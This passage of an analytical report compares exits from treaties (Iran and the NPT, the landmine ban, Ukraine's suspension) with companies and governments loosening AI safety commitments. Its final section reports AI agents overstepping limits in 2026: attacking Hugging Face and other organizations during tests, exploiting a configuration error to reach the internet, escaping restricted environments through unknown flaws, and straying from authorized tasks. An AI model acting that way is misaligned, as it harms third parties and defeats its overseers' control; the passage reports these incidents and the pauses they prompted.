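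Russia and China called the snapback invalid. They argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use the deal's remedies by breaking their own promises to protect trade with Iran and to lift some sanctions in October 2023. They also said the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure.

The Europeans had the stronger case on the text, because Resolution 2231 requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The deal also calls for the complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to use the dispute procedure, but the Europeans could point to their complaint of January 2020. Russia and China were more persuasive on fairness, since Iran was being punished for a collapse that the United States had begun. Their objection also matters in practice, because sanctions work poorly when two permanent members of the Security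 Council refuse to recognize them.

### Could Iran leave the NPT?

In January 2020, before the strikes, Iran threatened to leave the NPT if the Europeans took their complaint to the Security Council, according to Evans. The Europeans did so in 2025, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues that Iran may decide for itself whether its reasons for leaving satisfy the treaty's supreme-interests clause, as long as it acts in good faith. He quotes a 2007 American working paper, which conceded that the treaty gives no power to stop a withdrawal even if the reasons are "frivolous or improper". Like Kirgis, he does not treat proper notice as a condition of a valid exit. He considers Iran's complaints about sanctions, cyberattacks and the killing of its scientists at least as good as the American reasons for leaving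 the ABM Treaty.

Evans, writing after General Soleimani was killed, likewise found Iran's grounds for leaving the NPT arguably more defensible than those in earlier withdrawals. That seems generous for 2021, because the killing had little to do with the NPT's subject and the American sanctions broke a separate deal.

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 make Iran's case much stronger. A nuclear power and a state widely believed to have nuclear weapons bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards. Few events could be more closely related to the treaty's subject or more clearly threaten a state's supreme interests. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the partisan Iranian news agency ABNA, explains that Iran also fears inspectors' information could help its enemies choose targets.

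Iran could probably leave lawfully. The best objection is that it would be acting in bad faith, since it has stopped accounting for enough uranium for about ten bombs and may want to leave to hide it, whatever reasons it gives. But a government can honestly fear attack and also want a weapon, and the withdrawal clause does not require fear to be its only motive.

Leaving the NPT would end Iran's safeguards agreement, which lasts only as long as Iran is a party to the treaty, and its promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons. Evans reports wide support for a narrow reading of "manufacture" that covers building a weapon or its key components but not acquiring the material. On that reading, Iran can come very close to a bomb without breaking its promise, and inspections are the more immediate constraint. Iran would still be bound by the restored Security Council resolutions, which require it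 to stop enriching uranium, though Russia and China deny that these are in force.

### The position in December 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. On 18 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but they did not reach a final agreement within the 60 days allowed, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

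The Arms Control Association reports that the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 for refusing to admit inspectors, and voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act. In November, Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

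Iranian politicians have prepared to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but have not decided to do so. Lawmakers had registered ten withdrawal proposals by late October, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said parliament would pass a bill quickly once the leadership decided to leave (Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called for a discussion of withdrawal. One member of parliament claimed that the strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities had already pushed it out of the treaty, so it need not announce anything (TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*). This is legally wrong, because an attack does not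 end a state's membership and the treaty requires notice of withdrawal.

According to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei contradicted him in late November, saying that Iran remained a party to the treaty and still considered itself bound by it. Fakti also reported no sign of a formal notice of withdrawal.

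Iran seems to be using its threat to leave the NPT to deter further attacks. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed (Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026)). Within a week, the United States carried out limited strikes on Iranian air defences (Ynetnews' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026)). Iran did not give notice of withdrawal, perhaps because it regarded those strikes as too small to count. Iran also has little to gain from leaving while it can keep inspectors out of the bombed sites as a member. Giving three months' notice would the give the United States and Israel a reason to attack and time to prepare.

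Trump has put off his decision on further action until January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*. On 2 December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Trump currently saw no need for military action because economic pressure was working.

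## European states leave the landmine ban, 2025–2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were the first states to leave the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. The process took less than a year, from a joint recommendation in March 2025 to the last exit in February 2026. The treaty does not let a state leave during a war, but all five were at peace. Ukraine, which was at war, tried to suspend the treaty instead, and the other parties rejected the attempt.

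### A ban with no exit in wartime

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on, touches or comes near it. The Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, prohibits its parties from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring such mines "under any circumstances". It does not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles. Parties must also destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land and help victims. The treaty entered into force in 1999 and had 166 parties by mid-2025, including every member of the European Union and every member of NATO except the United States. China and Russia have never joined. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 94 parties have finished destroying their stocks, which totalled more than 55 million mines.

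Article 20 lets any party withdraw if it notifies the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explains its reasons. Unlike the supreme-interests clause, Article 20 does not require extraordinary events. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. But if the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

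Under the Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations. That treaty mainly limited what navies built in peacetime. The landmine ban is meant to protect people during and after wars, so a right to leave once a war begins would defeat its purpose.

The wartime rule also gives a government that fears an attack a reason to leave early. An attack during the six-month notice period would keep a state in the treaty even if it had given notice in peacetime. *Legality and Reality*, a brief from ICDS, a defence think tank in Tallinn, argues that the five states wanted to leave while they still lawfully could, because Ukraine no longer could. They probably also acted early because the treaty bans production and stockpiling as well as use, and a country that has destroyed its mines needs years to replace them. Finland does not plan to start production until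 2028, so leaving on the first day of a war would have been too late for it, even if the treaty had allowed that.

### Five notices in eight weeks

Lithuania had already left a related treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the exit, the first by any state, took effect on 6 March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that convention, so leaving brought Lithuania into line with its neighbours. It also showed that an EU member could leave a humanitarian weapons ban and face little more than criticism.

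Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban. They said that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in their weapons. Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his government would prepare to leave too, although he said Finland faced no immediate military threat.

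| State | Parliament approved | Notice deposited | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) called the parliamentary procedures formal but rushed.

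All five governments gave Russia's war against Ukraine as their reason. Estonia's notice referred to "exceptional circumstances", and *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, said the war had profoundly changed the security of Finland and of all Europe. Russia has the world's largest stockpile of antipersonnel mines and has used them extensively in Ukraine, while the treaty bound these neighbours but not Russia. Russia was already outside the treaty when each of the five joined, but the risk of having to fight it had since grown.

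These reasons might have met the stricter test of the supreme-interests clause, because a neighbour was fighting a large war with the weapons the treaty bans. Finland's admission that it faced no immediate threat would have weakened its case under that test, but Article 20 did not require an immediate threat.

Each state had to give its own notice, because the treaty has no procedure for leaving as a group. Leaving together still spread the criticism among five governments and suited their military plans. In 2024 the Baltic states had agreed to build the Baltic Defence Line, a belt of obstacles and fortifications up to 50 km deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus. Poland has a similar programme, East Shield. If one of these countries had stayed in the treaty, an attacker would have known which stretch of the border had no antipersonnel mines.

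### Did the armies need the mines?

Not long before the ministers' recommendation, two of the four armies had advised against leaving. Latvia's armed forces concluded in a January 2024 study that the country should stay in the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons could do the same job, that landmines did little to stop mechanized infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would occupy many soldiers in peacetime. In December 2024 the Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that Estonia did not currently need to leave the treaty to defend itself. Finland's armed forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider landmines a critical capability. The Finnish government finished a new review in March 2025 but did not publish it.

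In March, the ministers argued for having more options rather than for filling a gap that only these mines could fill. ICDS makes a fuller military argument, that mines slow an advancing army and steer it into areas that the defender's artillery and drones can hit. It adds that even troops with clearing equipment have to move slowly, and that fear of mines lowers their morale. Its main example is Russia's belt of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields in southern Ukraine, which was more than 800 km long and helped stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023.

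This example is weaker than it looks, because ICDS discusses all landmines together and the treaty already allowed the five states to use mines against vehicles. Antipersonnel mines add to these mainly by stopping soldiers on foot and by making it dangerous to remove anti-vehicle mines by hand. Russia now often attacks in small groups on foot, so stopping soldiers probably matters more than it did when Kalniņš gave his advice. The public decision to bring the mines back may also help deter Russia, though nobody can measure that.

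But landmines also harm civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, up from 6,279 in 2024. At least 84 per cent were civilians, and half of the civilians whose ages were known were children. Campaigners often quote these totals, but they include casualties from many weapons other than the factory-made antipersonnel mines that the five states want. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the casualties in 2024, and improvised mines caused 2,077. Still, 1,540 was three times the 2020 figure and the highest since 2011. Explosives also remain dangerous for decades, and the authorities in Finland and Poland still receive requests to clear those left over from the Second World War.

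Supporters answer that modern mines can destroy themselves after a set time, though ICDS concedes that some will fail to do so. A 1996 protocol on mines, which is separate from the Ottawa Convention and which all five states have joined, limits the failure rate for mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and each must have a backup feature that disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army scattered a million mines that met these limits, up to 100,000 could lie unexploded after a month and up to 1,000 could still be live after four months. Mines may fall short of these design standards in mud or snow, and clearance teams would have to treat every unexploded mine as live. The protocol does not require hand-laid mines to self-destruct if soldiers keep them behind marked fences and guard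 them, which is hard to do once the front line moves.

The case for leaving the ban is plausible, because antipersonnel mines would probably save far more people than they harmed if they prevented or stopped an invasion. By mid-2025 Russia's war had killed more than 13,300 civilians in Ukraine, while mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 293 people there in 2024. But the Latvian and Estonian armies had recently said they could defend their countries without antipersonnel mines, and neither government has published evidence that this advice was wrong, so they have not really shown that they needed to leave.

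### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005 and was in breach of it before 2025. It had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and in 2024 it accepted American antipersonnel mines. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree proposing withdrawal. But a notice of withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended, and on 18 July Ukraine notified the United Nations that it had suspended the treaty the day before.

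To suspend the landmine ban, Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances. It could not claim that Russia had breached the ban, because Russia was not a party. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2025) sets out the reasoning in the Ukrainian bill. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against Ukraine. According to the bill, Ukraine had relied on this promise when it joined the landmine ban and could not have foreseen a war with Russia. Another argument in the bill was that the general rules of the Vienna Convention still applied because the landmine ban does not mention suspension. The suspension was to last until the end of the war.

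Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic reply that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and does not let a withdrawal take effect in wartime. This is the strongest objection, because negotiators who barred states from leaving the treaty during a war can hardly have meant to let them suspend it instead. The argument about foresight is also weak. Ukraine may not have expected this particular war, but states agree to weapons treaties on the assumption that they may have to fight. Ukraine also waited until 2025 to claim that its circumstances had changed, although Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

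The critics' other main argument is less convincing. They argue that Ukraine cannot use Article 62 of the Vienna Convention because Article 73 excludes the outbreak of hostilities from the Convention's scope. That may be right, but it only means that other rules apply. Rules that the International Law Commission drafted in 2011 would let a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty that is incompatible with defending itself. This would have been a better argument for Ukraine than the Budapest Memorandum, but it probably fails too, because under the same draft, a treaty's own provisions for wartime apply if it has them.

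Ukraine also skipped the Vienna Convention's usual three-month wait, though it could plausibly have claimed special urgency. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland formally objected on 17 October 2025, followed by Norway three days later and Colombia in December. Several other governments, including Britain and France, sent less formal communications. Responsible Statecraft argued that under the Vienna Convention these objections should have halted the suspension. But no court or UN body was going to enforce that, and a UN official had told the parties in July that they would have to settle any dispute among themselves.

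They did so at their annual meeting in Geneva that December, which Ukraine did not attend. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) states that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and calls on Ukraine to engage with the other parties. The legal position is therefore fairly clear, but Ukraine has not changed its conduct. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used newly made antipersonnel mines, and The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) adds that some are 3D-printed or dropped by drones.

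The wartime rule kept Ukraine in the treaty, so it will not have to rejoin after the war. The other parties can then hold it to its duties to clear the land and destroy its remaining mines. But the rule had no visible effect on the conduct of Ukraine's government, which believed it was fighting for survival.

### Regret, and little else

The five withdrawals drew plenty of criticism. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was "gravely concerned" and started a campaign in support of disarmament treaties. At least 22 parties and the African states as a group expressed concern, and 101 Nobel laureates signed an appeal. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the public reaction of other parties relatively muted. At their December meeting, the parties "noted with regret" that the five had decided to leave, but also recorded that the five were exercising their national sovereignty.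 New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

Governments criticised the withdrawals more than they acted against them. They had few legal grounds for action because the treaty gave the five states the right to leave, and many of the critics were their allies. Canada, which hosted the treaty's signing in 1997 and now leads the NATO force in Latvia, expressed regret but blamed Russia. The treaty forbids its parties to help anyone do what it bans, so Canadian soldiers in Latvia may not lay antipersonnel mines or help Latvians lay them. This restriction could complicate joint defence plans, but it was not meant as a penalty for leaving.

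Ukraine had clearly broken the treaty but kept its foreign support. It received 28 per cent of all mine-action funding in 2025, according to The National. Cutting that money would have punished the people who live near the mines.

The United States, which never joined the treaty, loosened its own policy. On 2 December 2025, while the parties were meeting in Geneva, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the geographic limits that the Biden administration had placed on American use of landmines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) cites evidence that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa Convention does not ban mines of this type.

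### Did the exits spread?

No sixth state had left by late November 2026. Six European members of NATO have a land border with Russia, and only Norway stayed in the treaty. It also objected formally to Ukraine's suspension. Norway's border with Russia is short and in the far north, so it may have less use for mines than Poland does, but its decision shows that having Russia as a neighbour does not by itself make a state leave.

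Three states joined the treaty as the five were leaving. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon deposited its accession on 1 May 2026, during a war. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that Lebanon had held back for years because of its security situation. Lebanon gave up less by joining than Finland or Poland would have by staying, since it says it has never produced antipersonnel mines. It also has almost 16 square kilometres of mined land to clear. With Lebanon, the treaty has 162 parties, only four fewer than at its peak.

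New production may be a better measure of the exits' effect than the number of parties, because the campaigners' main fear was that the exits would make antipersonnel mines respectable again. Poland destroyed more than a million mines by 2016 and now intends to buy almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers, who could begin production by the end of 2026. Prime Minister Donald Tusk has said that Poland wants to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat. Finland, which finished destroying its own million mines in 2015, plans to make another million. Latvia and Lithuania have also said they intend to develop or acquire mines. Human Rights Watch mentions no such plan in Estonia, and it does not list any of the five countries among those that have used the mines.

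In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the five states to rejoin quickly, according to Diena.lt's *JT*, but none has done so. Poland has considered exporting mines to Ukraine, according to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams. Poland could now do this without breaking the treaty, but Ukraine would break it by accepting the mines.

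## AI commitments that companies and governments have loosened

No treaty yet caps the computation a developer may use to train an AI model, so no state has ever left one. The only binding convention on AI does not restrict training. The evidence on exit from AI limits therefore comes from weaker promises. Companies have written their own safety policies, an American president issued an executive order, and governments have made political commitments, the same kind of agreement that the United States had with Iran and abandoned in 2018. The makers of most of these promises can change them in a day, and several have done so.

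### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards, it had to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

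Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, ended that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to carrying out the industry measures on its own. The two lists differ most for AI that could automate the work of leading research teams. For the industry, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. For itself, it promises security research, complete logs of its AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and a published report that at least one outsider has reviewed.

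A promise to delay development survives in an appendix, for two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

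Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is probably the most likely situation and the one where a promise to pause would matter most. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and called this mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, says the company "would strongly consider" doing so, which does not oblige it to do anything.

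Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons on the day of the change. It had found that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that the federal government had made little progress on safety rules, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

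In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, so it was changing its promise because of an event it expected. The supreme-interests clause in arms treaties, by contrast, refers to events that "have jeopardized" a state's interests already.

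RAND's finding is Anthropic's best reason for loosening its pledge, because a pledge that cannot be kept does not protect anyone. But the finding does not explain why the company acted in February 2026. Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, so it could have kept the pledge until that happened. Anthropic said it preferred to restructure the policy before reaching the higher danger levels. This reasoning has some merit, because a company that waited would be rewriting its rules when it most wanted to break them.

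*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments the company would not follow in practice. However, it warned that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. A simpler objection is that a pledge to pause is only worth having if it holds when pausing would seriously disadvantage the company. Anthropic kept its existing protections against misuse, which it had found manageable, but gave up its unconditional promise about more dangerous models, which it expected to be a heavy burden.

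The procedure for changing the policy is easy compared with any treaty's. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It records what has changed, and in February it explained its reasons at length. The Washington treaty did not require Japan to explain its withdrawal.

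Anthropic can also move the point at which a commitment starts to apply. In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the July version, AI tools that only keep progress at a constant pace would not cross the threshold. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it to the full rate, they would have doubled the speed of research, but neither the threshold nor the promises to delay would apply. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is a reasonable view, but Anthropic is defining the threshold that limits its own conduct.

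### OpenAI's rival clause and Google's weapons pledge

OpenAI had made room for competitors ten months earlier. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks and decides on safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI said that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would:

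- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's

This resembles the escalator clause in the naval treaty of 1936, but that clause came with three months of consultation. OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor's system qualifies, and it promises an announcement but no waiting period.

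The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the total risk, so a company could honestly find no meaningful increase each time it relaxed a rule. The last condition sets a minimum standard, but the least careful developer determines what that standard is.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, said the document was too vague about how sure OpenAI had to be of its safeguards to be "much of a commitment". It added that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to "Critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level in the framework.

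In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a list of applications that it would not pursue. It had published the original principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but rule out no particular use. In their announcement, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

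All three companies cited competition or planned for it, but they changed their commitments to different degrees. OpenAI kept its requirements but described when it might relax them. Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on what its competitors were doing. Google removed an unconditional pledge and set no conditions for restoring it, so better behaviour by other companies would not bring it back.

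The law now requires some of what companies had promised voluntarily, and a company cannot loosen those requirements on its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the European Union's AI Act. Its separate Preparedness Framework remains voluntary where it goes further than the law. In California, a 2025 statute, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, SB 53 creates a legal duty to give reasons, but this duty applies after the change and does not delay it.

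### The revoked executive order

The United States government came closest to a rule about training compute in October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and to share the results of their safety tests. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters would exceed that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training data. The order did not cap training, so developers could go ahead with larger runs as long as they reported them.

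President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not have to give notice, persuade Congress or show that anything had changed. As with the Iran deal, the main change in circumstances was an election result. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) notes that the administration issued an AI Action Plan that July, along with an order to speed up data centre construction.

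Seventeen months later, in June 2026, Trump partly reversed himself by signing an order that provides for the government to review powerful models before their release. By then Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, according to Fortune (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that a draft of the order in May had proposed a 90-day review. Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the final order cut the period to 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

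Executive orders are easy to issue as well as revoke, so a government that had dropped one form of oversight could introduce another within weeks of deciding to. But a developer planning a model that takes a year to build could not have relied on either order lasting that long, and neither could a foreign government deciding whether to match American rules.

### A binding convention with wide exemptions

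The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its parties must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

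The convention would restrain the development of powerful models very little. Article 3 excludes national defence, and a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. The article also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy, so most training runs would be exempt. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities, but they can choose to deal with private companies through other measures. Ukraine said it would do this, in a declaration recorded by the Dutch Treaty Database.

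The convention is also easy to leave. Under Article 35, a party may denounce it at any time by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General, and its obligations end three to four months later, on the first day of a month. The party does not have to cite an extraordinary event, which the supreme-interests clause requires, or give its reasons, which the landmine ban requires.

No state could have left the Council of Europe's AI convention by mid-2026, because it was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In June the Dutch Treaty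 Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no date for entry into force. Governments were more willing to sign than to ratify, and Armenia and Albania both signed in the first half of 2026.

These exemptions probably explain why the exit clause is so simple. A government can keep its military and intelligence work outside the convention without leaving it, so it has less need for a special emergency clause. Negotiators of a limit on AI training could not make the same exemptions, because military and intelligence projects are among those the limit would most need to cover.

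### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

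The accord is one page long. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, including in hacking and in biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor are to check that these controls work, and a board committee is to oversee the process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length, including the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

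The accord regulates how a developer supervises its work but does not limit the work itself, so a company could do all of this and still train a model of any size. It also leaves the details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or standard testing method, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu (2026) summed up the terms for companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

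Published accounts of the accord mention no end date, notice period or procedure for leaving. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, so a company can presumably leave by announcing that it is doing so, or by quietly failing to hire an auditor. The difference between withdrawing and violating still matters a little, because American consumer law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers. A company that claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it would take a greater legal risk than one that openly dropped it.

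Two months is too short to judge whether the companies have kept their promises, and outsiders would struggle to check without published audits. One signatory, Jensen Huang, was no longer Nvidia's chief executive by 20 November. The text commits the companies as well as the people who signed, but his successor could easily drop the promise. A law would prevent that, but Trump does not seem eager for one. In November he declared that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

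### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). A few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). These agreements don't limit what either country may build. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

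The leaders went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. But VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Even Bessent's account leaves the promise unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an interview in which he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target mid-battle would break the first version but not the second. Without a written text, neither government can show that the other has broken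 the promise, and either could abandon it without anyone noticing.

The understanding did not slow the competition between the two countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. He may be right that such agreements can coexist with competition, as they did in the Cold War, but the nuclear treaties of that period had written terms, numerical limits and eventually inspectors.

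### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work in 2026, although no law required it. The first pauses followed break-ins, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

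Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra,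 which it had planned to release that month, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

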